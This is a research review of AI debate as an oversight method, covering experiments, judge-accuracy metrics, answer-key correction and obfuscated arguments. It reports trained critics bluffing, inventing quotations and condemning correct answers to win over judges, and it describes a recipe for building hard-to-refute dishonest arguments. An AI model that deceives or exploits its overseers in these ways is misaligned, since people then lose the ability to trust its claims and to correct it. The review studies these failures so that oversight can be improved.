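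Training could also make obfuscated arguments harder to recognise. One prompt told a critic that couldn't find a mistake to direct the judge to the part that most needed attention, without suggesting that the solution was right. Another prompt told the critic to confirm right solutions. After training, critics with either prompt behaved the same way and rarely conceded anything. A critic that suspects a mistake but can't find it presumably wins more votes by naming a plausible one. In a transcript from late in training, that critic would look like any other bluffing critic.

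The results of a side experiment are slightly more consistent with obfuscation. The researchers froze the proposer and used true answers to train the critic in two ways. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge was too noisy or too hard to persuade, but they didn't read these transcripts closely. Some critics may have been able to tell that a solution was wrong but not where the error was.

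Prompting a model to deceive was a poor way to study deception after training. When the researchers told the proposer to give convincing wrong answers, it did so at first, but training overrode the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win. Accuracy recovered to about the usual peak.

### Weaker judges and longer critiques

To see how much the result depended on the judge, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. Its agreement with the key fell most with no critic, less with a critic, and least when the proposer could also reply to the critique. With the reply, the proposer came close to the accuracy it had reached with the normal judge and no reply. Adding the reply had not helped the normal judge.

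The debates were poor. The critic mostly bluffed, often by making up quotations or claiming that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. When the proposer could reply, it became more aggressive too, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. The judge could have exposed the made-up quotations by checking them against the solution, but it failed to do so.

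The normal judge also failed in preliminary runs without a word limit, where critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Most of the proposer's answers were presumably right, so the rate of false rejections would have been very high. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, prevented this. The researchers think debate training without some such restriction will probably teach models to exploit the judge.

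The 150-word limit also restricts an honest critic, who may need more space to explain a subtle mistake. This matters especially for obfuscated arguments, where the honest side has something complicated to explain. An error rate measured with short critiques may not hold for debates in which the critic needs more space.

### Better proposals and worse verdicts

Another team trained debaters at about the same time and found that the judge got worse. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and they debated the harder problems in MATH, an older collection of competition questions. The main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model. As in the experiments by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, a proposer gave a solution, a critic attacked it, and the debate reward did not use the answer key.

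The proposer's accuracy on test problems rose throughout. With the weak judge, it ended up between the levels reached by training without a critic and by training on true answers. But in the longer form of debate, the judge's agreement with the answer key dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct proposals. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive terms. With a judge as strong as the debaters, the same thing happened more slowly.

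A proposer can improve under such a judge because training compares its attempts at the same problem with one another. Suppose the judge accepts only 20% of right proposals and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects four out of five right answers, but a right answer still gets four times as much reward as a wrong one on average, so training still favors right answers. The judge's error rate and the trained model's share of wrong answers can therefore move in opposite directions. A safety case like the one by Buhl and colleagues depends on the model's share of wrong answers.

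Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think the two experiments' results differ mainly because of the questions. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and correctly judge most solutions, so the other team limited its reasoning to make the task harder. Their own experiment used harder problems, stronger models and more thorough training.

Easy problems might cause this failure directly. If most proposals are right, a critic whose reward depends on rejection has few real mistakes to find and mostly practices attacking correct work. Critique length probably mattered too. The Qwen critics could write several hundred words, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues saw their own critic take over when they set no length limit. Letting the critic speak last is a less likely cause, since it also did so in their main experiment. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time, and the MATH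 results come from a single random seed.

In these false rejections, the critic made forceful assertions. As before, it didn't obfuscate by hiding a flaw in a long argument. Some of its attacks contradicted its own earlier statement that the proposal looked correct.

### Selecting persuasive arguments instead of training

A cheaper way to imitate training is best-of-N sampling, which means generating many arguments and keeping the ones the judge rates highest. Khan and colleagues did this for debates about stories. Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, applied it to proposers and critics separately. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took about 52,500 calls and cost roughly $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then scored the debates.

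Suppose we rank the 50 answers from lowest to highest by the judge's score, draw *n* at random with replacement, and keep the highest-ranked one drawn. The chance of keeping the answer at rank *r* is (*r*/50)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/50)^*n*. For the highest-scoring answer, that is 2% when *n* is 1 and about 18% when *n* is 10. Raising *n* favours persuasive answers in much the same way as training does, without changing the model.

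On ten programming questions from LiveCodeBench, selecting answers for the judge alone raised the judge's scores but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique reversed the drop in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference.

The pattern varied by type of question. Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions, including visual puzzles and machine-checked proofs. Selection for the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles, while the rebuttals did harm on the proofs.

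The finding that an ordinary critic is enough seems to conflict with preliminary training runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, in which a critic that didn't learn alongside the proposer was no better than no critic. The amount of optimization pressure may explain the difference. A proposer that trains for many steps against the same critic can learn what that critic misses, while best-of-N only selects among answers the model would have written anyway. Best-of-N also treats each question separately, so the proposer can't learn a trick that works on all of them. A low error rate under best-of-N sampling is therefore weak evidence about what will happen in training.

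Two of the programming questions show what the strongest critics could and couldn't do. In the first, the proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases and found no failure, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique reduced this to zero with a counterexample. The critic considered a random walk that starts in the middle of three points in a row, and the average number of steps it needs to visit both ends. The formula gives 6 and the critic said the correct value is 4, but it is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other. The formula does fail on this case, so the verdict was right, but the judge reached it by accepting false arithmetic.

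The second question comes closer to an obfuscated argument than anything else in these experiments. The program was wrong, but even the strongest critique included no input on which it failed. The critic argued that the program's search method could skip over the best value, which is probably true. But the program gave the right result in every example the critic worked through.

Even so, the critic had named a doubtful step, and running the program on more inputs would have revealed the failure. The prompt also forbade the critic to concede, so it would have objected to a correct program too, and its objection doesn't prove that it had detected an error. It also had to write without any hidden reasoning, and might have found the failing input if it had been allowed to reason first.

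### Prover-estimator debate with very small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on QuALITY questions, using the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. In this protocol, one debater (the estimator) assigns probabilities to the other's subclaims. A stronger commercial model checked the last subclaim.

Training changed very little. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its opponent behaved almost exactly as it had before. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims were barely related to the claim they were supposed to support.

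Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that are good in theory don't necessarily give models something they can learn, and they consider the problem structural, not just a matter of scale. Their evidence that it is structural is thin, because they tested no model above 8 billion parameters and kept the debates shallow, both of which they list as limitations. They also didn't measure obfuscation. The estimator learned directly from the checker's labels, so even a success would not have shown that debate works without a source of true answers.

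If training barely changes the debaters, a steady error rate is not evidence that debate stays reliable when debaters are trained to win. Before interpreting the error rate, an experimenter should confirm that later checkpoints win debates against earlier ones.

### Comparing one checkpoint with another

The false acceptance rate can rise during training even if no debater has learned to mislead the judge. Suppose training reduces a proposer's wrong answers on 1,000 test problems from 400 to 250. The remaining 250 will tend to come from the hardest problems, where the judge was already more likely to be fooled. Comparing verdicts only on problems that the proposer got wrong at both checkpoints removes much of this effect.

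The experimenter can separate changes in the proposer from changes in the critic by keeping the wrong answers from the first checkpoint and having each later critic attack them. If the judge rejects more of these old answers as training goes on, the critic is getting better. If the judge also accepts more of the wrong answers from later checkpoints, the proposer is improving faster than the critic. The same test on right answers from the first checkpoint would show whether the critic is learning to persuade the judge to reject them, as it did in the MATH experiments.

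Before looking at the answer key, the experimenter should also decide when to stop training. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest error rate uses information that nobody will have for unverified questions, so it makes debate look safer than it would be on them. The error rate at the end of training is less biased.

Finding obfuscated arguments takes an extra step, because trained critics don't report when they can't find a mistake. For a sample of false acceptances, the experimenter can give the true answer to a copy of the model without debate training and allow it much more time to find the first wrong step. If the copy finds one quickly, the critic either missed the mistake or failed to make it clear to the judge. If the copy finds nothing, the case may be an obfuscated argument, or the answer key may be wrong. An increase in such cases from one checkpoint to the next would be a warning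 even if the total error rate stayed the same.

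## Turning verdicts into an error rate

A debate about a proposed answer can end in four ways, because the answer is either right or wrong and the judge either accepts or rejects it. The counts of these outcomes contain all the information the verdicts provide about the judge's errors. Researchers usually publish a single score calculated from the counts, and different scores can rank the same two judges differently.

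One can recover the counts for Claude Opus 4.5, judging Claude Opus 4.6 on 119 logic puzzles, from the percentages that Elasky and colleagues report:

| | 72 right answers | 47 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 69 accepted, 3 rejected | 33 accepted, 14 rejected |
| Debate | 71 accepted, 1 rejected | 22 accepted, 25 rejected |

The false acceptance rate was 70% in consultancy and 47% in debate. The false rejection rate was 4% in consultancy and 1% in debate.

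### Five scores made from four counts

Let *f* be the false acceptance rate, *r* the false rejection rate, *b* the base rate of wrong answers, and *p* the share of all answers that the judge accepts. The last column below shows an imaginary judge who accepts every answer.

| Score | Formula | Consultancy | Debate | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 − *bf* − (1 − *b*)*r* | 0.697 | 0.807 | 0.605 |
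| Balanced accuracy | 1 − (*f* + *r*)/2 | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.500 |
| Youden's J | 1 − *f* − *r* | 0.256 | 0.518 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | Mean of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers | 0.615 | 0.773 | 0.377 |
| Matthews correlation | J × √(*b*(1 − *b*) / (*p*(1 − *p*))) | 0.358 | 0.613 | 0 by convention |

The F1 score for right answers is 2A/(2A + E), where A is the number of right answers the judge accepted and E is the judge's total number of errors. For consultancy this is 138/(138 + 36), or 0.793. The F1 score for wrong answers replaces A with the number of wrong answers the judge rejected, which gives 28/(28 + 36), or 0.438.

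Accuracy is one minus the judge error rate. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones, since a judge who accepts every answer scores 60.5% on these puzzles. Elasky and colleagues make this point in a discussion under their post, where they give such a judge an accuracy of 60.8% and a macro-F1 of 0.378. (They probably counted 120 puzzles instead of 119.) They also write there that the Opus judge "always agrees" with the consultant, but in their own results the judge rejected 17 of the 119 answers.

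*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing between judges by balanced accuracy, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight and doesn't change with the base rate as long as *f* and *r* stay the same. Youden's J has the same information on a different scale. When a proposer's true accuracy rises, the share of its answers that the judge accepts rises by J times that increase. An improvement of 10 percentage points would raise that share by 2.6 points under the Opus consultancy judge and 5.2 points under the debate judge. In training, if acceptance earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0, J is the average reward for a right answer minus the average reward for a wrong one.

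Collot and colleagues compared scores for choosing a judge in 100,000 simulated scenarios, each with three candidate judges. Picking the judge with the highest balanced accuracy gave the best ranking of models in 75.2% of scenarios, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 and 67.5% for accuracy. The simulated judges had error rates drawn evenly from 0 to 100%, so many were far worse than any judge a researcher would consider.

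Balanced accuracy and J don't show which kind of error the judge makes more often. A judge with *f* = 5% and *r* = 45% has the same J as one with *f* = 45% and *r* = 5%, although false acceptances usually do more harm in training.

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) favour it because a high value also requires most acceptances and most rejections to be correct. However, it changes with the base rate. For a judge with *f* = 20% and *r* = 10%, the coefficient is 0.70 when half of the answers are wrong and 0.45 when 5% are. Chicco and colleagues advise ignoring it if the test set's base rate differs from the one that matters, as it usually does in debate experiments.

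The Google DeepMind team that trained debaters on mathematics tracked its judge with this coefficient while the proposer was improving. The proposer's improvement probably had little effect on the coefficient. If *f* and *r* stayed the same, an increase in the proposer's accuracy from 66% to 75% would lower the coefficient only from 0.70 to 0.68.

Chicco and colleagues also point out that combining three numbers (the base rate and the two error rates) into one loses information. A debate study should therefore publish the four counts, whichever headline score it uses.

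### An objection to macro-F1

Macro-F1 depends on how often a judge accepts answers, even when the judge is guessing. Julian Michael, lead author of the 2023 study with skilled human debaters, raised this in a comment on Elasky and colleagues' post. Suppose half the answers are wrong and two judges guess at random. The judge who accepts 50% of answers gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, and the judge who accepts 90% gets about 0.40. Michael's comment gives 0.18, which isn't the macro-F1. Judges accept more answers after consultancy than after debate, so debate could score higher even if they learned nothing from it.

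Elasky and colleagues agreed that macro-F1 has this weakness and checked how much it mattered. A judge who guessed, but accepted as many answers as Qwen3.5-35B did on the programming problems, would score 0.487 after consultancy and 0.498 after debate. Guessing therefore explains about 1 point of a 14-point gain. They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, and debate's advantage remained significant in all five pairings where they had found one.

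Debate does better than consultancy, but how much better depends on which score is used. The table shows three of the pairings, with gains in percentage points or hundredths of a score.

| Debaters and questions | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, programming | +14.0 | +14.3 | +7.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, mathematics | +15.5 | +6.3 | +2.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, mathematics | +6.4 | +5.8 | +5.0 |

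Debate helped the larger Qwen pairing slightly more on mathematics than on programming when measured by macro-F1, but less than half as much when measured by balanced accuracy. Part of the reason may be that macro-F1 rises steeply when a judge that rejects almost nothing starts rejecting a few wrong answers. If the judge rejects no right answers and a share *s* of the wrong ones, the F1 score for wrong answers is 2*s*/(1 + *s*). Near *s* = 0, each extra percentage point of wrong answers rejected adds about one point to macro-F1 but only half a point to balanced accuracy.

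### How often the debated answers are wrong

The same judge can have very different error rates depending on the proposer. Take a judge who accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones:

| Debated answers that are wrong | Judge error rate | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 67% |
| 50% | 15% | 18% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 1.2% |

In the bottom row, a thousand debates include 50 wrong answers, of which the judge accepts 10, and 950 right answers, of which the judge accepts 855. So 10 of the 865 accepted answers, or 1.2%, are wrong.

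Accepting every answer unread would give an error rate of only 5% here, less than half the judge's, but it would let through 50 wrong answers instead of 10. The judge catches the other 40 but also rejects 95 right answers, a tradeoff that may or may not be worthwhile. Someone who compared only the error rates would miss this tradeoff and conclude that the judge was useless.

When experimenters assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, half the answers defended are correct, however often the model would have been right by itself. A 15% error rate in such debates is therefore not enough to estimate what share of accepted answers would be wrong in use. We also need the model's own accuracy on the questions people would use it for.

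The table assumes that *f* and *r* stay the same as the base rate changes, which may not be true of people. Someone who knows that a model is usually right has a good reason to trust it, and may check its answers less critically.

### People overseeing a model that is usually right

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested people in that position. They recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer and argument, and knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also got a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4.

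GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The participants were right on 74% without the list and 73% with it, so they would have done at least as well by accepting every answer. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers on average, even when those answers were wrong. Some said that they had found nothing to contradict the model, and took that as support for its answer.

The participants moved less towards GPT-4's wrong answers than towards its right ones, so they weren't blindly deferring. They also had limited help, since experts thought that on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, only 39% of the suggested points would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

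This was open consultancy with web access rather than debate. In a preliminary experiment that came a little closer to debate, 192 people answered questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could only chat with it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read an argument for each answer were right 73% of the time.

A consultancy experiment can't detect this problem if a coin flip decides whether the model argues for the right or wrong answer. A judge who always defers is then wrong half the time, so almost any method that exposes false answers looks like an improvement. Recchia and colleagues say they know of no public test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a leading model. But they didn't vary how often the model was right, so their results don't show how quickly false acceptances rise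 with trust.

### Measuring the incentive to be truthful

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to judge accuracy as a metric for a related reason. They imagine a procedure called OpenTrust, in which the model picks any answer and the judge always believes it. OpenTrust would have high judge accuracy because current models mostly pick true answers, even though it involves no oversight and would reward a model just as much for lying.

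Their alternative, the agent score difference, compares two runs on the same question. The model argues for the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. The judge's probability for the answer being argued is *p*₁ in the first run and *p*₀ in the second, and the score is log *p*₁ − log *p*₀. If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero because both probabilities are 1.

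The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, since they come from separate conversations. They do add up to 1 when identical debaters speak simultaneously, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater one calls "the model". The agent score difference then measures the judge's accuracy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say that comparing debate with consultancy on judge accuracy alone is misleading, because accuracy reflects the incentive to tell the truth in debate but not in consultancy.

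The experiments used squared errors instead of logarithms, because log 0 is infinite. The resulting formula simplifies to 2(*p*₁ − *p*₀). If the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, its average is twice Youden's J, measured with assigned answers.

The score was tested on 100 school arithmetic problems. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and stronger models, some with a calculator, did the arguing. Out of a maximum of 2, debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, a judge with no help scored 1.24, and a judge that read a single one-sided argument scored 1.23. Consultancy, in which the judge could question the model arguing to it, scored 0.28 to 0.37, so the judge was evidently much easier to mislead in conversation.

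The score depends on how well a model lies when told to, and current models may lie less skilfully than one that had learned to deceive. It is also an average, so it can look good even if a few false arguments succeed completely. The score estimates the pressure that training would put on the model, but it can't replace the error rate because it doesn't measure how often the model would actually choose the false answer.

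### Correcting for wrong keys

Suppose each question has two possible answers, the judge's true error rate is *e*, and a share *h* of the recorded answers is wrong. The experimenter records an error when the judge is wrong and the key is right, or when the judge is right and the key is wrong. If wrong keys are no commoner where the judge errs than elsewhere, the observed error rate is

*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*h*.

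Solving for *e* gives (observed rate − *h*)/(1 − 2*h*). If the observed rate is 12% and 5% of the keys are wrong, the true error rate is 0.07/0.90, or 7.8%. The result is sensitive to *h*. It would be 10.4% if 2% of the keys were wrong, and 4.8% if 8% were. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate medical tests without a perfect reference, reports several published corrections of this kind for references with known error rates.

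Errors in the answer key distort the false acceptance rate much more when the proposer is usually right. In the base-rate table's case of 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones, a key that mislabels 3% of each would count about 28 right answers as wrong, and the judge would accept most of them. The measured false acceptance rate would rise from 20% to about 46%, while the measured overall error rate would rise only from 10.5% to 12.9%.

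The correction fails if the wrong keys cluster on hard questions, where judges also make more mistakes. For example, 1,000 debates might include 800 easy questions, where the keys are all right and the judge errs 5% of the time, and 200 hard questions, where a quarter of the keys are wrong and the judge errs 30% of the time. As before, 5% of the keys are wrong and the experimenter observes a 12% error rate, so the correction gives 7.8%. But the judge made 100 errors, so the true rate is 10%. In 15 of the hard debates, the judge and the key were both wrong and therefore agreed, so the experimenter did not count those errors.

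If the observed error rate is 12% and 5% of the answer keys are wrong, the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 17% without an assumption about which questions have wrong keys. It is 7% if the judge is right whenever the key is wrong, and 17% if the judge makes the same mistake as the key every time. The judge could share some of the key's mistakes if a similar language model wrote the key. The usual correction gives a figure near the low end of the range.

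### Rechecking only the lost debates

Correcting an answer key by rechecking only the debates where it disagrees with the verdict can remove errors from the count of wrong verdicts but never add any, because this skips debates where the judge and the key made the same mistake.

In the example with hard questions, a perfect review of the 120 disagreements would find 35 wrong keys and leave 85 wrong verdicts. The estimate would be 8.5%, still below the true rate of 10%.

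Researchers who evaluate medical tests call this discrepant resolution or discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that statisticians typically advise against it because it produces biased estimates. The US Food and Drug Administration describes the method's problems in *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*.

The remedy is to recheck a random sample of the agreements too. If the experimenter reviewed 200 of the 880 agreements and found three shared mistakes, we would expect about 13 among all 880. Adding them to the 85 remaining errors gives an error rate of 9.8%. The reviewers should not know the verdicts, or they may look harder for excuses when the judge was marked wrong.

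### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model edits the project's code, and tests check whether the edit works. Experienced software engineers vetted the collection in 2024, with three reviewing each problem. Even so, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page cites an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems were faulty and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

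OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems. OpenAI picked them because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of about 82 (59.4%).

In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions. A working solution that gives the function another name fails the tests. If a proposer wrote such a solution in a debate, a judge who accepted it would be right, but the experimenter would record a false acceptance.

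We can't apply the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failing. But even if the other 362 problems had no faults, 16.4% of the benchmark would be faulty, well above the earlier estimate of 5–10%. An experimenter who used 16.4% in the correction above, with an observed judge error rate of 12%, would get a negative number. This can happen when a fault doesn't affect every answer, or when the judge and the answer key tend to be wrong together.

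The audit was also unlikely to find tests that accept bad programs, because OpenAI looked at failures and a model usually passes such tests. These tests can be common. In BigCodeBench, Elasky and colleagues flagged 243 of the 1,140 tasks for tests so weak that a trivial program could pass.

Memorised answers can also hide faults in a benchmark. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 of the tasks the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning recalled release notes that mentioned a parameter the tests required but the task description didn't ask for.

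### Margins of error when debates share a question

Experimenters often hold several debates on the same question or show one debate to several judges. The verdicts then tend to be right or wrong together, so they carry less information than the same number of verdicts on different questions. With *m* verdicts per question and a correlation *ρ* between them, a total of *n* verdicts is worth about *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones.

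Khan and colleagues collected 953 human verdicts on 47 questions about stories, roughly 20 per question. If the verdicts were independent, the 12% error rate would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way. If verdicts on the same question had a correlation of 0.2, the 953 verdicts would be equivalent to about 196 independent ones, and the margin would be about 4.5 points.

A simple way to allow for this is to resample whole questions, as Elasky and colleagues do. The experimenter draws questions at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, keeps all the verdicts on each question drawn, and recalculates the error rate. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. To compare debate with consultancy, the experimenter uses the same drawn questions for both and calculates the difference in error rates each time.

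Resampling questions doesn't account for differences between judges, which matter when a small group of people gives all the verdicts. Recchia and colleagues used a model with separate terms for participants and questions. Questions varied about three times as much as participants (standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 in log-odds), so in their data, treating verdicts on the same question as independent would have been a worse mistake than ignoring differences between participants.

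The interval for false acceptances depends on the number of wrong answers, not on the total number of debates. The Opus judge accepted 22 of 47 wrong answers after debate, a 95% interval of roughly 33% to 61%. If the experimenter has corrected for wrong keys, the interval should also include the uncertainty about *h*. One way to do this is to draw a new value of *h* from its plausible range in each repetition.

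## Whether obfuscation is rarer on questions with checkable answers

A margin of error accounts for chance in which questions were sampled, but not for differences between verified questions and questions whose answers nobody can check. Debate researchers worry most about a difference in how often a false argument has a flaw that neither debater can find.

### How large the bias would be

Suppose obfuscated arguments appear in a share *v* of debates on verified questions and in a larger share, *v* + *d*, of debates on unverified ones. Let *a* be the judge's error rate in debates with an obfuscated argument and *b* the error rate in all other debates. (This *b* isn't the base rate of the previous section.) The measured rate is *va* + (1 − *v*)*b*. The target rate is (*v* + *d*)*a* + (1 − *v* − *d*)*b*. The measured rate is therefore too low by

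*d*(*a* − *b*).

Suppose 2% of debates on questions with verified answers are obfuscated, compared with 20% of debates on other questions, and the judge errs in 50% of obfuscated debates and 8% of the rest. The measured error rate on verified questions is then 8.8%, while the rate on the other questions is 16.4%, nearly twice as high. If the judge erred in only 15% of obfuscated debates, the two rates would differ by 1.3 percentage points.

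The formula assumes that *a* and *b* are the same for both sets of questions, which is doubtful. If they are *a*′ and *b*′ on unverified questions, the gap is

*d*(*a* − *b*) + (*v* + *d*)(*a*′ − *a*) + (1 − *v* − *d*)(*b*′ − *b*).

If unverified questions are also harder to judge in ordinary debates, and the error rate in those debates rises from 8% to 20%, the target rate becomes 26%. More than half of the gap between 8.8% and 26% is then unrelated to obfuscation.

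A very cautious judge can make the formula misleading. If the judge rejects every argument that is too long to check, *a* may be lower than *b*. The formula would then imply that more obfuscation reduces the error rate. But this judge also rejects sound arguments that are too long to check, and those are probably also more common on unverified questions, which would make *b*′ higher.

When each debate is about one proposed answer, applying the formula only to false acceptances and counting only debates about wrong answers is cleaner. If debates about correct answers were also counted, the share of obfuscated debates would change whenever the proposer became more accurate, even if its false arguments were no easier to refute.

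### Three meanings of "checkable"

"Checkable" can mean that the experimenter knows the answer, that the honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument, or that the judge can confirm a flaw once someone points it out. A verified answer guarantees only that the experimenter knows the answer, while obfuscation depends on whether the honest debater can find the flaw.

A question can have a verified answer and still be open to obfuscation. For example, an experimenter could multiply two random 1,024-bit primes, keep them secret and ask whether the product is prime. The experimenter would know the answer for certain, but the debaters would be in the same position as with RSA-2048. Both would know that the product is composite, but the honest one couldn't say which interval contains a factor. The experimenter could end the debate by revealing one of the primes, which the judge could check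 with a single division. Anyone with a computer can make thousands of such questions.

If the experimenter asked instead whether the smaller prime ends in 3, neither debater would know the answer, so a wrong verdict would result from ignorance rather than obfuscation.

The table gives some other combinations.

| Question | Does the experimenter know the answer? | Can the honest debater find the flaw? | Can the judge confirm it? |
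|---|---|---|---|
| What a character did, when one line of the story settles it | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Whether the product of two secret primes is prime | Yes | No | Yes, if shown a factor |
| Which of two logical chains is valid, with a weak judge | Yes | Often | Often not |
| Whether an untested program crashes | No | Often | Yes, by running it |
| Which of two research plans is better | No | Unclear | Often not |

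A question without an answer key may still be easy to debate. Nobody knew the answer for the untested program beforehand, but a critic who finds an input that crashes it has settled the question.

The secret primes are also an example of what *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* calls a trapdoor, a solution that someone plants in a problem otherwise too hard to solve. The post suggests letting the critic use trapdoors during a debate. In the factoring case, the critic could multiply two primes of its own and challenge the proposer to say which interval contains a factor. A proposer that can't do this has no good grounds for its claims about the original number. According to the post, the idea works for some kinds of problem and fails for others.

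### Why obfuscation may be rarer on verified questions

Many verified questions can be settled by short evidence, such as a line of a story that shows what a character did or an input that shows a program is wrong. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes a simple model in which such evidence guarantees the right verdict. In the model, the world is a long list of features, and the answer depends on some of them. Both debaters know all the features and take turns revealing one at a time, and the judge updates correctly on each. If the answer depends on at most *N* features and each debater has *N* turns, either debater alone can reveal everything relevant, so the other can't mislead the judge. If there are fewer turns than relevant features, the verdict may be far from the truth.

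Kovařík and Carey contrast questions where it is easy to see who won, such as the solution of a system of equations, with questions where a misleading argument may beat the right answer, such as which of two immigration policies is better. Their model contains no obfuscated arguments, because the debaters know everything. But it does show that when a few facts settle a question, stating them is enough, so an honest debater may not need to find an opponent's mistake.

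The way people build answer keys also favours such questions. QuALITY and GPQA kept questions on which careful readers or specialists mostly agreed. If several specialists independently reach an answer within an hour or so, there is presumably a way to work it out in about that time. A question is likely to be dropped as ambiguous if a subtle false argument misleads good specialists.

A benchmark of research judgement gives some idea of how much this kind of filtering can raise agreement. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model. Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement was 68%, counting only preferences they held with strong confidence. The final benchmark keeps only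 the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differ by at least two points out of five, and agreement on those was 77%. Some of the increase came from researchers changing their minds, often because they had misread a proposal, and the rest came from leaving out close calls. An error rate measured on those 92 pairs would be a poor guide to the error rate on close calls.

Another reason is that people can recalculate many verified answers. A critic or judge who suspects a mistake in a long derivation can solve the problem another way and compare the results, without having to find the faulty step. Even in the factoring example, a judge with a computer could run the primality test and ignore the argument about intervals. There is no comparable calculation for deciding which experiment a laboratory should run next.

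Barnes and Christiano give a more general reason, based on the difference between step-by-step reasoning and learning patterns from a lot of data. An expert may be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could check at every step. The expert's concepts make the question easy, but an argument that avoids those concepts may be so long that the expert couldn't find a mistake in it. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions are like this. Most benchmark questions aren't, because someone had to be able to justify the recorded answer.

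### Physics questions with known answers

The best evidence on the other side comes from Barnes and Christiano's 2020 physics debates, which used problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They labelled one answer to each problem as honest and one as dishonest. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they studied, and it would look just like an honest argument.

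Barnes and Christiano published some of these arguments as trees. The dishonest answer, for example "It speeds up", is at the top. The dishonest answers to the smaller questions below it are together meant to imply it, and each of those rests on further questions. The argument fails if some answer doesn't follow from those below it, or if a dishonest answer is plainly worse than the honest alternative. They found no easy way to locate the failure without checking the whole tree. At the early branches, they couldn't tell which half contained it.

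The honest arguments were hard to check too. Two honest argument trees had around 30 claims each, with less than half of the argument written out. At the bottom of the trees, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether a claim was almost certain or 96% likely. The judge would often have needed at least 99% confidence in a single claim to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

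Their recipe for a dishonest argument in ordinary language is a looser version of their method from formal logic. The debater rests the answer on a related claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that claim in the same way.

After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false claims to make the answer easy to defend. The procedure does not depend on whether the experimenter has an answer key.

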